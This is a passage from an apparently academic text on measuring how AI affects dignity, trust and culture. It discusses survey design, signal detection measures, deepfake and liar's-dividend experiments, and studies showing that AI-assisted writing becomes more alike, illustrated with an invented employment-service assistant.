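Critics of quantification say numbers look more exact than they are. The 17.5% figure has a margin of error of about two percentage points, but that covers only sampling error. If the assessors counted every reported event, including those that people didn't mind, the figure might be 30%. Publishing both figures would show readers how much the result depends on the definition. Johnson (2026), in *Measuring the Machine*, similarly wants evaluations of generative AI to capture distributions instead of single verdicts.

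A second complaint is that measurement leaves political choices to experts. Counting four violations and ignoring suspicion is a political decision that is hard to see in a finished percentage. Coproduction and a published definition reduce this problem but don't solve it, since few jobseekers will check the weighting. Written reports have a similar weakness, because their writers choose which interviews to quote.

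Numbers can also become targets. If bonuses depended on the dignity figure, managers might try to raise it by programming the assistant to tell jobseekers they are valued, or by sending out the questionnaire just after a job offer. The service can make such manipulation harder by letting an outside body choose the sample and by keeping the figure out of bonuses, but then managers also have less reason to improve the figure.

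Supporters of measurement reply that organisations ignore what they don't measure. The employment service already knows its costs and how quickly people find work. If it doesn't measure dignity, a manager who wants to replace caseworkers with the assistant can show a saving, while opponents have only anecdotes. Fourie cites a comparison of 43 national AI strategies with global AI indices, which found that the indices underrepresent social impact. This supports the claim that societal effects go unmeasured, but it doesn't show that governments ignore them for that reason. The case for measurement is strongest when a decision depends on how common a harm is or whether it is growing.

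In other cases a qualitative finding is more useful. A percentage for a group of 15 deaf jobseekers would mean little, but their accounts could show that the assistant keeps telling them to phone employers. One such account may be enough to justify fixing it. Interviews are also better when people don't yet agree on what to count, or when a questionnaire would be too much of a burden, as Turn2us found some existing surveys were for people desperately seeking financial help.

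Qualitative work can also follow change over time. Changing Realities (2026), which collects people's accounts over a long period, reports that its Scottish participants generally agree that the benefits system has treated claimants with more dignity and respect since Scotland took over part of it. Reports of findings like this should state how many people took part, how researchers found them and who disagreed. If the employment service then needs to know how many others have had the same experience, the participants' own words are a good source of survey questions.

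## Measuring effects on trust

Trusting something means being willing to rely on it when it could let you down. The employment service would need several sets of questions to find out whether its AI assistant has damaged trust, because jobseekers can trust the assistant, the service, the news and other people to very different degrees. Solaiman and colleagues suggest separate surveys of trust in AI systems, in the organisations that develop and use them, and in the media.

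| Trust in | Example from the employment service | What would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| The AI system | A jobseeker follows the assistant's advice on benefit rules | The advice is usually right |
| The institution using it | A jobseeker expects the service to treat people on their merits | The ranking is fair and staff correct its mistakes |
| News and recordings | A jobseeker believes a video of a minister announcing benefit cuts | The minister really said it |
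| Other people | An employer believes an applicant's letter | The applicant is honest |

These kinds of trust can move in opposite directions. Someone who catches the assistant in a mistake may trust it less, but may trust the service more if a caseworker fixes the mistake the same day. Distrust can also spread from AI to the executives who promote it, as in the European and US surveys described in Euronews' *AI has failed to win people's trust. Its makers?* (2026). A single question such as "Do you trust AI?" would mix trust in the technology with trust in the people behind it.

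AI can reduce trust between people even when nobody lies. *Generative AI and Perceptual Harms* (2024) reviews evidence of a "replicant effect", in which people trust each other less once they suspect that AI helped with a message. Researchers have found this effect in chats, online dating and email. Most people can't reliably recognise AI-written text and often rely on misleading signs such as wordiness, so an employer may also distrust an applicant who wrote every word herself.

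### When less trust is not a harm

Measures of trust should test whether people's trust in a system matches its trustworthiness. Suppose the assistant's advice on benefit rules is right 70% of the time, and jobseekers follow 90% of the good advice and 80% of the bad (all invented figures). The service then adds a warning when the assistant is unsure, and jobseekers now follow 88% of the good advice and only 40% of the bad. The share of all advice they follow has dropped from 87% to about 74%, which looks like a loss of trust, but they are much better off because they follow half as much bad advice.

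AI use can also affect trust between people. According to *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (2025), readers treat messages labelled as AI-assisted as weaker evidence of the sender's moral character. That seems reasonable, since a warm letter takes little effort if an AI drafts it.

Distrust can harm people even when it is justified. If the service treats older jobseekers unfairly, they are right to distrust it, but those who stay away may miss training that would have helped them. The remedy is to make the service fairer. A campaign to restore confidence without doing so would worsen the mismatch between jobseekers' trust and the service's fairness.

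Checking the match is easiest for news, because fact-checkers can often establish what is true. *From trust in news to disagreement* (2024) compared people's average trust in news items with labels that marked some of them as misinformation. When a misinformation item and a regular item are picked at random, the misinformation has the lower average trust score 88% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. This figure is based on ratings averaged across many people, so individuals may do worse, and people still placed considerable trust in some misinformation. Institutions have no comparable labels, so assessors would have to compare trust in the employment service with evidence such as how often appeals succeed and how quickly staff correct errors.

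### Instruments and their weaknesses

The most common instrument is a survey scale. Respondents rate their agreement with several statements, such as "I trust the media", and researchers average the answers. Scales are cheap and easy to repeat, but people may say they distrust a source and still rely on it. A useful scale must also produce lower scores for less trustworthy sources or systems. *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures* (2024) tested this for questionnaires on trust in AI by showing people videos of self-driving cars and chatbots that worked well or badly, including a chatbot that said 50 is bigger than 5,000.

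Trust games measure trust by what people do with money. In the standard version, a player receives an amount such as €10 and can send any part of it to a stranger. The experimenter triples the amount sent, and the stranger decides how much to return. If the player sends €6, the stranger gets €18, and if the stranger returns €9, the player ends up with €13. The amount sent indicates trust and the amount returned indicates trustworthiness, so researchers can check whether the two match. They could also have an AI write some of the strangers' messages to see whether players then send less. But the amount sent also depends on how generous players are and how much they dislike gambling. The game is also not much like depending on a public agency for rent money.

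Behavioural records, such as how often people use a service or cancel a subscription, show what people do outside an experiment, but people can use a service without trusting it. *Social Media Clones* (2025) describes earlier work on a "trust paradox", in which people are far more willing to use AI than their trust in it would suggest. Jobseekers who would lose their benefits if they stopped logging in to a service will keep using it whether or not they trust it.

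Some behaviours are better evidence of trust than others. Prajod and Cools (2026), in *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, gave 40 people news articles with different amounts of detail about AI's role in writing them, and recorded whether they checked the sources or chose to subscribe. Interviews suggested that readers checked sources mainly because the topic interested them, whereas their decisions to subscribe depended mostly on trust. The result is tentative because the sample was small, but it is a good reason to ask some participants why they acted as they did before treating a behaviour as a measure of trust.

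Experiments that expose people to synthetic media are the best way to find out what changes their trust. Researchers randomly assign some people to see a deepfake (an AI-made recording of something that never happened) or a warning about deepfakes, then compare their answers with those of a control group. Most of these experiments test a single exposure and measure trust a few minutes later, while real exposure builds up over years. *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, a meta-analysis, found that people were more sceptical of headlines shown with an image or in a social media format than of plain-text headlines. Because presentation affects scepticism in this way, the overall level in an experiment is less informative than the difference between its groups.

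A deepfake can still influence people after a warning, though experiments also tend to assume that disbelief removes its influence. *The Continued Influence of AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Despite Transparency Warnings* tested this assumption in three experiments with 175, 275 and 223 people, using a deepfake of someone apparently confessing to a crime. In one condition, the researchers told participants that a genuine video was fake, then corrected this at the end. Any study of this kind needs such a debriefing because it may otherwise cause the distrust it is meant to measure.

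### Telling accuracy from scepticism

If people believe less of what they see, they may have become better at spotting fakes or simply more suspicious. Signal detection theory separates these two possibilities. Researchers show people true and false items and record H, the share of true items they believe, and F, the share of false items they believe. They then calculate:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −0.5 × [z(H) + z(F)]

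The function z converts a share into a position on the normal (bell-shaped) curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Half the curve lies below the middle, so z(0.50) is 0, and 80% of it lies below 0.84, so z(0.80) is 0.84. The theory assumes that each item seems plausible to some degree, that true items seem more plausible on average, and that people believe any item whose plausibility passes a cut-off. The value d′ is the distance between the average plausibility of true and false items, so a higher d′ means people are better at telling them apart. The value c is the position of the cut-off, which is 0 if people are equally ready to believe and disbelieve, and positive if they lean towards disbelief. Some researchers reverse the sign of c, so readers should check which version a paper uses.

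In this invented case, assessors test jobseekers on news clips before and after a year of heavy publicity about deepfakes.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| True clips believed (H) | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| False clips believed (F) | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| H − F | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| d′ | 1.37 | 1.42 |
| c | −0.16 | 0.33 |

Before the publicity, d′ is 0.842 + 0.524 = 1.37, and c is −0.5 × (0.842 − 0.524) = −0.16. Afterwards, d′ has barely moved, but c has risen by about half a standard deviation. People have become more sceptical of all news, genuine or fake, but no worse at telling the two apart. Readers given only F would conclude that belief in fakes had halved, while readers given only H would conclude that trust in genuine news had collapsed. In the earlier example of the assistant's warnings, by contrast, d′ rises from 0.44 to 1.43, because jobseekers rejected far more bad advice but hardly any more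 good advice.

Whether the extra scepticism does harm depends on how common false clips are and how bad each kind of mistake is. *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids* (2020) explains that these two facts determine the best cut-off. With the same invented values of H and F, the share of wrong judgements would change as follows.

| Share of clips that are true | Wrong judgements before | Wrong judgements after |
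|---|---|---|
| 95% | 20.5% | 34% |
| 50% | 25% | 25% |
| 20% | 28% | 19% |

If 95% of clips are true, the sceptics reject 19 additional true clips for every additional false one. Their scepticism is worthwhile only if believing a false clip is more than 19 times as bad as rejecting a true one. That might hold for a fake message from a bank, but probably not for most news. The same shift in c can therefore harm users of a newspaper's website but help users of a platform full of scams.

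Real data sometimes show this pattern. In *Echoes of Doubt*, Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 897 Canadian adults to watch a two-minute video on how AI can create political disinformation, a similar video on AI art, or no video. Participants then judged whether the events in four genuine and four AI-generated news items had happened. The disinformation video made no clear difference to d′ (0.14 after the video and 0.12 without it), and both groups did little better than chance. But the odds of rating an item as fake were 16% higher after the video, for genuine and fake news alike. With the sign used here, c was 0.22 after the video and 0.07 without it, though this difference could be due to chance.

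The test was short, which makes individual scores unreliable. With four genuine items, a person's H can only be 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, and z is infinite at 0 and 1. Tulin and colleagues adjusted those two values by 0.01, as is common. Someone who got all eight items right would then have a d′ of 4.65. An adjustment of 0.05 would make it 3.29. An assessor should use more items, or at least check that the result holds with a different adjustment.

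Training can have the same effect as a warning. In the online game Bad News, players learn the tricks of disinformation by producing it. *Re-examining the bad news game* re-analyzed the available experiments and found that in all but two cases the game made people more inclined to disbelieve news without making them better at telling true from false.

Average belief ratings can't show how well people tell true articles from fake ones. *A Cross-Cultural Assessment of Human Ability to Detect LLM-Generated Fake News* (2025) asked people to rate true and fake articles about South Africa from 1 (definitely fake) to 5 (definitely true), and used the average rating across all articles as a proxy for trust. South Africans averaged 3.45 and people from other countries 3.04. The South Africans' ratings were more accurate on true articles and less accurate on fake ones, which is what we would expect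 if they were simply readier to believe any article.

A single value of c can also hide the effect of people's politics on what they believe. *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?* lists "myside bias" as a separate reason why people believe false claims, alongside poor discrimination and a low cut-off. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) studied comments on an AI-made recording in which Sudan's army chief appeared to order soldiers to occupy civilians' homes. Commenters mostly distrusted the post, but only 10.3% of comments mentioned AI, and commenters largely judged the post by whether it suited their political views. Assessors can detect this effect by calculating c separately for claims that suit a person's politics and claims that don't.

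### Experiments on synthetic media

An early experiment by Vaccari and Chadwick, published in 2020, suggests that deepfakes can make people uncertain without fooling them. They showed 2,005 British adults one of three versions of a deepfake in which Barack Obama insults Donald Trump. Two were short clips, and the third was the full video, which reveals that it is fake. In each group, about 15% to 17% of viewers believed the insult was real. But 35% to 37% of those who saw the short clips were unsure, compared with 27.5% of those who saw the full video.

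Viewers who were unsure also reported less trust in news on social media. The researchers estimated that the short clips, by making viewers unsure, reduced this trust by a tiny 0.015 points on a four-point scale. They randomly assigned the videos but not the uncertainty, so unsure viewers may have differed in other ways. The study also lacked a control group that saw no deepfake.

Schiff, Schiff and Bueno tested the liar's dividend in five experiments with 15,287 Americans in 2021 and 2022. Participants learned of a real scandal involving a former politician, and some groups then received an invented statement that the story was false. When the scandal appeared as text, the false denial raised support for the politician by about 0.2 standard deviations compared with silence, a medium effect by the conventions of political psychology. When it appeared as video, three of the four tests found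 no clear gain. Trust in the media did not change measurably compared with silence, though it was 0.12 standard deviations lower after a claim of misinformation than after an apology. The apology may have raised trust by confirming that the journalists were right.

Video may no longer offer much protection against false claims that evidence is fake. Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, showed 182 people in Germany a genuine clip of one of two American politicians slurring their words, then either an apology for being drunk at work or a false claim that the clip was a deepfake. People who read the false claim rated the politician's leadership about 1.2 points higher on a seven-point scale and were more likely to think someone had manipulated the video. But this mistaken belief accounted for only 0.2 of the 1.2 points. The apology presumably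 damaged the politician's reputation, which may explain much of the gap. A third group that saw no response would have helped to separate the effects of the apology and the false claim. Most participants were students, and the data come from early 2024.

Grohmann and colleagues found no direct effect on trust in the media. People who thought the clip was fake trusted the media less (a correlation of −0.20), but those who already distrusted the media may have been more inclined to call it fake.

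The most informative experiment followed real readers' behaviour for months. Campante, Durante and colleagues (2025), in *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption*, worked with Süddeutsche Zeitung, a respected German newspaper, in February and March 2025. There, 17,199 readers, 94% of them subscribers, took one of two quizzes. The treatment group tried to tell AI-generated pictures from real ones and got 28% of the questions right. The control group guessed which countries similar pictures came from and got 88% right. The researchers could link about 6,000 readers' answers to their visits and subscriptions.

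| Outcome | Effect of the AI quiz |
|---|---|
| Concern about misinformation | Up 0.31 standard deviations |
| Average trust in six news outlets and platforms | Down about 0.1 standard deviations |
| Trust in Süddeutsche Zeitung | Down about 0.05 standard deviations |
| Daily visits to the newspaper's site | Up 2.5% in the first three days |
| Subscribers remaining after five months | Up about one percentage point, or a third fewer cancellations |

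Readers trusted the newspaper slightly less and used it slightly more. The research team argues that AI makes every source less reliable, but a careful newspaper is affected less than its rivals, so it becomes relatively more valuable. An assessor with only the visit records would have concluded that trust had risen, and one with only the survey might have predicted cancellations. Trust in the newspaper fell by only 0.02, from about 2.9 on a scale with a maximum of 3.

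Campante and colleagues presented results in July 2026 that give some idea of how long the effects last. The increase in visits was no longer statistically clear after the first five days, and it came from heavy readers, while light readers showed no change. In February 2026, a survey of a different sample found no effect on concern or trust. The original effect may have faded, or the new respondents may have been harder to influence, since their trust in the newspaper averaged 2.997 out of 3. These results don't show how people who already distrust newspapers would react.

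AI images may affect behaviour less when people see them without a quiz. In *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) showed 2,870 British adults the same article with either a news agency's photo or a matching AI image. Some of the images carried a credit or label. Demand for the outlet's newsletter barely changed on average. Many participants couldn't correctly recall where the picture came from, so the result may reflect inattention as much as tolerance of AI images.

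Effects on trust between people look more consistent. *Through the Looking-Glass* (Navajas Fernández, Hancock and Jakesch, 2026) found in two experiments, with 2,000 participants in total, that AI-mediated video reduced people's trust in others and their confidence in their own judgements. If employers start interviewing applicants through such tools, the employment service should measure trust between people separately from trust in the service.

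These experiments suggest that fakes and warnings about them can increase doubt, and that false claims of fakery can help politicians, but that a single exposure has little or no effect on general trust in the media. They don't rule out a larger effect from years of exposure.

### What opinion trends can establish

Repeated surveys cover those years, but they have no randomly assigned comparison group living without AI. Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026) compares opinions in more than 30 countries. Between 2024 and 2025, agreement with several positive statements about AI rose strongly in Indonesia, while trust and excitement fell markedly in some other countries. In the same report, India and Nigeria rank highest both for trust in AI and for intentional use of it at work, while Germany, Slovakia and the Czech Republic rank low on both. Trust may lead people to use AI, use may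 lead them to trust it, or younger workforces may do more of both.

A well-run series of surveys can show that answers to the same question have changed by more than chance would explain. Suppose 62% of jobseekers say they trust the service one year and 58% the next. If the service surveys a new random sample of 1,000 people each year, the margin of error for the change is about 4.3 percentage points, so the 4-point drop could be due to chance.

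A panel, which questions the same people each time, can detect smaller changes. Suppose 60 of 1,000 panel members stop trusting the service and 20 start to. The net fall is again four points, but the margin of error is only about 1.7 points because most people's answers stayed the same. The service can also see who changed their minds, such as people the assistant had given bad advice. But distrustful people may drop out of the panel, and repeated questions about trust may make members think about it more than they otherwise would.

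Neither design can show on its own that AI caused the fall, and a trust question can't show whether the fall was justified. To test whether it was, the service could add 20 true and 20 false statements about its own rules to each year's survey, presented as answers from the assistant, and correct the false ones afterwards. Tracking d′ and c alongside the usual trust question would then help show whether jobseekers were becoming better at judging the assistant's answers or just more suspicious of them.

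## Measuring effects on culture

A survey of jobseekers can show whether they trust the employment service, but not whether letters across the country have become more alike, because each jobseeker sees only their own.

AI could affect a culture in three ways. First, a system may portray the culture badly, for example by drafting letters that make applicants from a farming region sound backward. Testers can find this by running the system. Second, people may start to express themselves more alike. Third, languages and practices may decline, for instance if parents stop teaching their children a regional language that no software handles well. The second and third effects are changes in people's behavior, so assessors need data on what people write, say and do.

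### How systems portray cultures

Automated scores are the easiest way to check how an AI system portrays a culture. A program can compare generated images with reference photographs, or count skin tones to see how varied the people are. *The Case for "Thick Evaluations" of Cultural Representation in AI* (Qadri, Díaz and colleagues, 2025) calls such methods thin because they cover what is in the picture but not what it means to the people it shows. In a thick evaluation, members of the culture interpret the portrayal themselves.

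The team, all at Google, worked with 37 people in India, Pakistan and Sri Lanka. Participants drew on their own experience to write requests for images, such as Punjabi women in front of a mosque in Lahore. They commented on the results individually, then discussed them in workshops of about four hours. The researchers deliberately didn't define a good representation, and drew five dimensions from what participants said.

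| Dimension | Question | Participants' example |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrectness | Does a real object look right? | The model couldn't draw Sri Lanka's Lotus Tower |
| Missingness | Is something expected absent? | Images of Sri Lanka, an island, had no beaches |
| Specificity | Does it fit this particular group? | Women in Pakistan wore clothes that looked Arab |
| Coherence | Do the parts belong together? | People went boating at a gurdwara, a Sikh place of worship |
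| Connotation | What does the image suggest about people? | Every Pakistani man had a beard |

An automated score could assess images of the Lotus Tower, since there is only one tower to compare them with. It would probably miss the error in the boating scene, because the water, the boats and the building might each look right. A single score would also hide disagreements among participants. In Pakistan, one participant defended images of women in traditional clothes as typical, while another wanted at least one image in four to show a modern woman.

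Workshops are slow, and 37 people can't show how often a model makes these mistakes. Even participants from the same country didn't know all of each other's customs. Qadri and colleagues want both kinds of evaluation, and leave later work to test which dimensions suit which method. A sensible start would be to let workshop participants decide what matters, then automate only the checks that have one right answer.

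Testers can also compare a system's values with a population's by putting the same survey questions to both. If m is the model's answer to a question and g is the group's average answer, the distance over K questions is:

D = √[(m₁ − g₁)² + … + (m_K − g_K)²]

Suppose people rate the importance of modesty and ambition from 1 to 5. Southerners average 4 and 3, northerners average 2 and 4, and the employment service's assistant answers 2 and 5. The assistant's distance is √(0 + 1) = 1 from the north and √(4 + 4) ≈ 2.8 from the south. These averages hide disagreement within each region, and the assistant's survey answers may not match the values expressed in the letters it drafts. A large distance also doesn't show that anybody's values have changed. To detect a change, the service would have to survey jobseekers repeatedly.

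### Measuring whether texts become alike

To compare texts, researchers usually turn each one into an embedding, a list of numbers from a language model. Texts that the model treats as similar get lists that point in similar directions. The cosine similarity of two embeddings a and b is:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

The top line multiplies the matching numbers and adds the results, and the bottom line multiplies the lengths of the two vectors. Real embeddings often have thousands of numbers, but for the two-number embeddings (3, 4) and (4, 3), the similarity is (12 + 12) ÷ (5 × 5) = 0.96. The mean pairwise similarity of n texts is the average similarity over all n(n − 1) ÷ 2 pairs.

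In this invented case, assessors compare two application letters from the north with two from the south. They make this comparison for letters written without an assistant, letters from an assistant that uses one style for everyone, and letters from an assistant that uses a separate style for each region.

| | Written alone | One style for all | One style per region |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two northern letters | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
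| The two southern letters | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| Average of the four north–south pairs | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Average of all six pairs | 0.55 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Gap (within regions minus between them) | 0.19 | 0.03 | 0.19 |

Both assistants raise the overall average to 0.77. The difference between the regions almost disappears when the assistant uses one style for everyone, but remains when it uses regional styles, although people within each region then write much more alike. An assessor therefore needs to know the difference between regions as well as the overall average.

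Neither figure shows which group's writing became more like the other's. To find out, assessors can compare southern letters written with the assistant to northern letters written without it, and then swap the groups. If similarity rises from 0.49 to 0.65 in the first comparison but only to 0.53 in the second, the southerners' writing has shifted more.

All these figures depend on the embedding model, so a similarity of 0.8 from one model can't be compared with 0.5 from another. They also reflect topic, length and tone as well as ideas, so two letters about the same vacancy will be fairly similar whoever writes them.

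Lexical diversity can be measured by counting words, without an embedding. The simplest measure, the type-token ratio, divides the number of different words by the total number of words. "I work hard and I learn fast" has six different words out of seven, a ratio of 0.86. Longer texts repeat more words, so assessors should compare texts of equal length. The ratio also measures variety only within a text, so a thousand copies of the same letter would all score well if that letter had a varied vocabulary.

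### Experiments with writers

An early experiment found that AI could improve individual stories while making them more alike. Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story. They randomly allowed some writers to request one idea from GPT-4, others to request up to five, and the rest none. Another 600 people rated the stories. Those by writers offered five ideas scored 8.1% higher on novelty and 9.0% higher on usefulness (roughly, how publishable they were) than stories written without AI. Writers who had done poorly on a creativity test gained the most.

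Doshi and Hauser then measured how similar each story was to the average of the others in its group, on a scale from 0 to 100. Similarity rose by 0.9 points with one idea and 0.7 with up to five. These increases are small on the 100-point scale, but the scores of all the unaided stories lay within 8.1 points of each other.

Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, tested whether AI suggestions move one culture's writing towards another's. They asked 60 people in India and 58 in the United States to write in English about a favourite food, public figure and festival, and to write an email asking their boss for leave. About half, chosen at random, saw suggestions from GPT-4o as they typed. A survey confirmed that the Indian and American participants differed on eight of ten values.

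| Measure | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Average similarity of Indian and American essays | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| How often a classifier identified the writer's country, all tasks | 90.6% | 83.5% |
| How often it did so for the emails alone | 82.9% | 60.0% |

Similarity between the countries rose by 0.44 standard deviations, more than similarity within India (0.26) or the United States (0.33). AI also moved Indian essays further towards unaided American ones (0.22) than it moved American essays towards unaided Indian ones (0.12). The email result is the most striking, because always guessing "Indian" would have been right for 55% of the emails written with AI. Indian writers used a less varied vocabulary than Americans without AI, but an equally varied one with it, so vocabulary within the texts became more diverse while the two countries' writing became harder to tell apart.

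The significance tests treat 6,960 pairs of essays as independent observations, but each essay appears in dozens of pairs, so the evidence is weaker than the test results suggest. Indian participants also accepted more suggestions (25% versus 19%), which may explain part of the difference in direction. Agarwal and colleagues count this heavier use as part of the effect, which is reasonable if people use such tools the same way outside the laboratory.

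### Similar answers from different models

People might avoid convergence by using different assistants, but only if those assistants give different answers. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 100 open-ended requests to more than 70 models and collected 50 answers to each request from every model. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among one model's answers to a request was above 0.8. The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two models from the same company produced an identical motto for a self-help page.

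How similar models' answers appear depends on the comparison used. Jiang and colleagues mention that randomly paired answers score only 0.1 to 0.2, but they offer this as a guide to the scale, not a proper baseline. A later re-analysis, *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026), used answers from 43 of the original models to measure the similarity between replies to the same request that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median score for these pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% scored above 0.8. In the original study, 61% of same-request pairs scored above 0.8, even with a setting meant to increase variety. The higher share still indicates some convergence, but two answers can score above 0.8 without sharing an idea.

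Schaeffer and colleagues also had a language model label what each answer compared time to. A river appeared in 90% of the original answers, so they were highly concentrated by a measure that doesn't depend on embeddings. But time was among the least varied of the twelve topics they tried with newer models, and people have compared time to a river since antiquity. Neither study has human answers for comparison. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect some online but left them out because they suspected AI had written most of them.

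### Alike in words or in ideas

Similar answers from models don't necessarily lead to similar work by people, because people can choose, edit or ignore what they get. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, Burtch (2026) studied 61,565 programs submitted to 285 contests on Kaggle, a machine-learning competition site, between 2019 and mid-2026. Code is useful here because researchers can separate wording from method more easily in code than in prose.

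Burtch measured similarity by counting fragments of code and by using embeddings designed for code. To check these measures, he built test programs that combined five methods with five ways of naming variables. The fragment counts grouped the programs by variable names, while the embeddings grouped them by method.

After ChatGPT's release, the contest programs became more alike in wording, but their methods showed no clear change. One example of the similar wording is the arbitrary number that programmers choose to make random results repeatable. By May 2026, 92% of the programs that set one used 42, a reference to a comic novel. Contests with more AI-written comments had slightly more similar methods, but this link was half as strong as the one for wording.

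Burtch attributes this to people choosing the method themselves and leaving the details to the assistant, so only the details converge. Prose may follow the same pattern. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) describes an analysis by Sourati and colleagues of 880,000 texts, in which writing became simpler and more uniform while its core content stayed the same. But Kaggle rewards people for finding a better method than their rivals, which gives them a reason to choose it themselves. If jobseekers let the assistant decide which parts of their lives to mention, the content of their applications could converge too.

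### Following words through writing and speech

Single words are easier to follow over time than whole styles. Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, compared the share of abstracts containing a word in 2024 (p) with the share expected from the trend before ChatGPT (q):

q = p₂₀₂₂ + 2 × max(p₂₀₂₂ − p₂₀₂₁, 0)

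A word's excess use is the gap δ = p − q or the ratio r = p ÷ q, where p is the observed share of texts containing the word and q is the expected share. Suppose "spearheaded" appears in 2% of application letters in 2021, 3% in 2022 and 12% in 2024 (invented figures). If the rise of one percentage point a year had continued, the 2024 share would have been 3 + 2 × 1 = 5%, so the gap is seven percentage points and the ratio is 2.4. The gap is better for common words and the ratio for rare ones.

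Kobak and colleagues studied 15.1 million biomedical abstracts from 2010 to 2024 and found that "delves" appeared 28 times as often in 2024 as earlier trends predicted. The words that surged during the pandemic mostly named topics, such as "remdesivir", while those that surged in 2024 were almost all stylistic. By counting abstracts that contained at least one of a group of these stylistic words, the researchers estimated that AI had processed at least 13.5% of the abstracts published in 2024. The true share is probably higher, because careful writers delete such words.

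Word counts measure the spread of AI use better than they measure how similar abstracts have become, because a rare word can become 28 times as common without making abstracts much more alike. They also can't distinguish a scientist who pasted in AI text from one who has picked up the word.

Unscripted speech largely avoids the pasting problem. *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024, since updated with data to April 2026) uses transcripts of 824,634 podcast episodes that a classifier had judged spontaneous. The team compared each word that ChatGPT favours with a set of words that it doesn't favour but that had followed the same trend before its release. In science and technology podcasts, "delve" was 44% more common 13 to 18 months after the release than its comparison words would predict. Of the 36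 words that ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common.

Use of "delve" peaked around mid-2024 and later fell to 15% below the comparison, perhaps because people had learned to associate it with AI and newer models used it less. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" stayed more common. An assessor who had stopped measuring in 2024 would have wrongly concluded that the rise of "delve" was lasting.

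The team also ran an experiment in which 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that used one synonym rather than another, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After a three-minute distraction, participants described new pictures aloud. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23%. Only 3% of participants had noticed anything about the chatbot's vocabulary. The experiment shows that people can absorb words from a chatbot without realising it, but it does not show that they still use those words a month later or that their ideas change too.

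### Whether languages and practices lose ground

Writing about a culture can lose detail without the culture itself changing. In Agarwal and colleagues' study, Indian participants who wrote about Diwali with AI tended to mention lights, sweets and family gatherings, while those who wrote alone more often described worship and rituals. Both groups may celebrate in the same way. Three of the 36 Indians who wrote with AI named sushi as a favourite food, compared with none of the 24 who wrote without it, but these numbers are too small to show that anyone's tastes had changed.

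To measure loss, assessors need to know who still uses a language or follows a practice, in which situations, and how old they are. The employment service could record the share of southern applicants who write in their regional language, and ask whether they speak it at home and with their children. If that share fell from 30% to 18% (invented figures) while use at home stayed the same, the language would have declined in one official setting. If young parents had also stopped using it, the loss would be much harder to reverse. Schools, migration and television also affect these figures, and a head count doesn't show how well people speak the language.

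To test whether a style has disappeared or merely gone unused, the service could ask some long-term users to write a letter without the assistant. If their regional style returns, the assistant has hidden it rather than eliminated it, at least for now.

### Whether convergence is a harm

One argument that convergence is harmful is that society loses variety when people draw on the same few sources. Doshi and Hauser compare their result to a social dilemma, in which each person's best choice leaves everyone worse off. Each writer gains by using AI, but readers get a narrower range of stories. Shared tools can also lead to shared mistakes. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) cites work showing that decisions based on one model can go wrong in the same way everywhere.

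The dilemma is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it fully. Raters liked the aided stories better individually, though nobody asked them whether fifty aided stories were worse to read than fifty unaided ones. Some convergence is harmless, as when programmers all choose 42. If the convergence is mainly in wording, as in Burtch's contests, society may lose little that it needs.

Unequal influence is a stronger objection. In Agarwal and colleagues' study, Indians' writing moved further towards American writing than Americans' writing moved towards Indian writing. Indians also had to correct suggestions more often and gained less speed from each one they accepted. The researchers describe this as a form of cultural imperialism, and warn that Westernised text will become training data for later models. Their experiment supports the claim that writing shifts, but it doesn't measure the effect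 on later models or any loss of identity. Still, it is fair to object when one group does most of the adapting and had no part in choosing the standard.

One argument for convergence is that it helps people who were held back when writing varied more. *Applications of Large Language Models in Medical Research* reports that over 80% of indexed scientific journals publish in English and argues that AI helps non-native speakers overcome this barrier. Indian participants finished their tasks 35% faster with AI suggestions. Common conventions also help readers, since an employer with eighty application letters can find the relevant facts sooner if they all follow the same order.

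Similarity scores can make this benefit look like a loss. If the assistant helps 500 people apply who would not have otherwise, their uniform letters raise the average similarity, even though nobody has given up a style. Assessors should therefore report results for established writers and newcomers separately.

Convergence alone does not establish a harm. It matters much more whether people wanted the change and what they lost by it. The service could tell southern applicants how often the standard style and their own each lead to an interview, then let them choose. If the rates were equal and most still chose the standard style, it would be hard to say that the assistant had harmed them. If they chose it only because employers rejected the other letters, they would have converged under pressure, and the service would have reason to try to change the employers' behaviour as well as the assistant's.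 Even a free choice could disadvantage others, such as neighbours who never use the assistant and whose letters now look old-fashioned.

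## Measuring distributional injustice

If employers reject letters written in a southern style, southern applicants lose interviews and wages as well as a way of writing. An assessor can look for such losses in the system's own decisions, for example by counting how many northern and southern applicants the employment service's assistant shortlists. The assessor can instead examine who in society ends up with income, work, access to useful tools and power over others.

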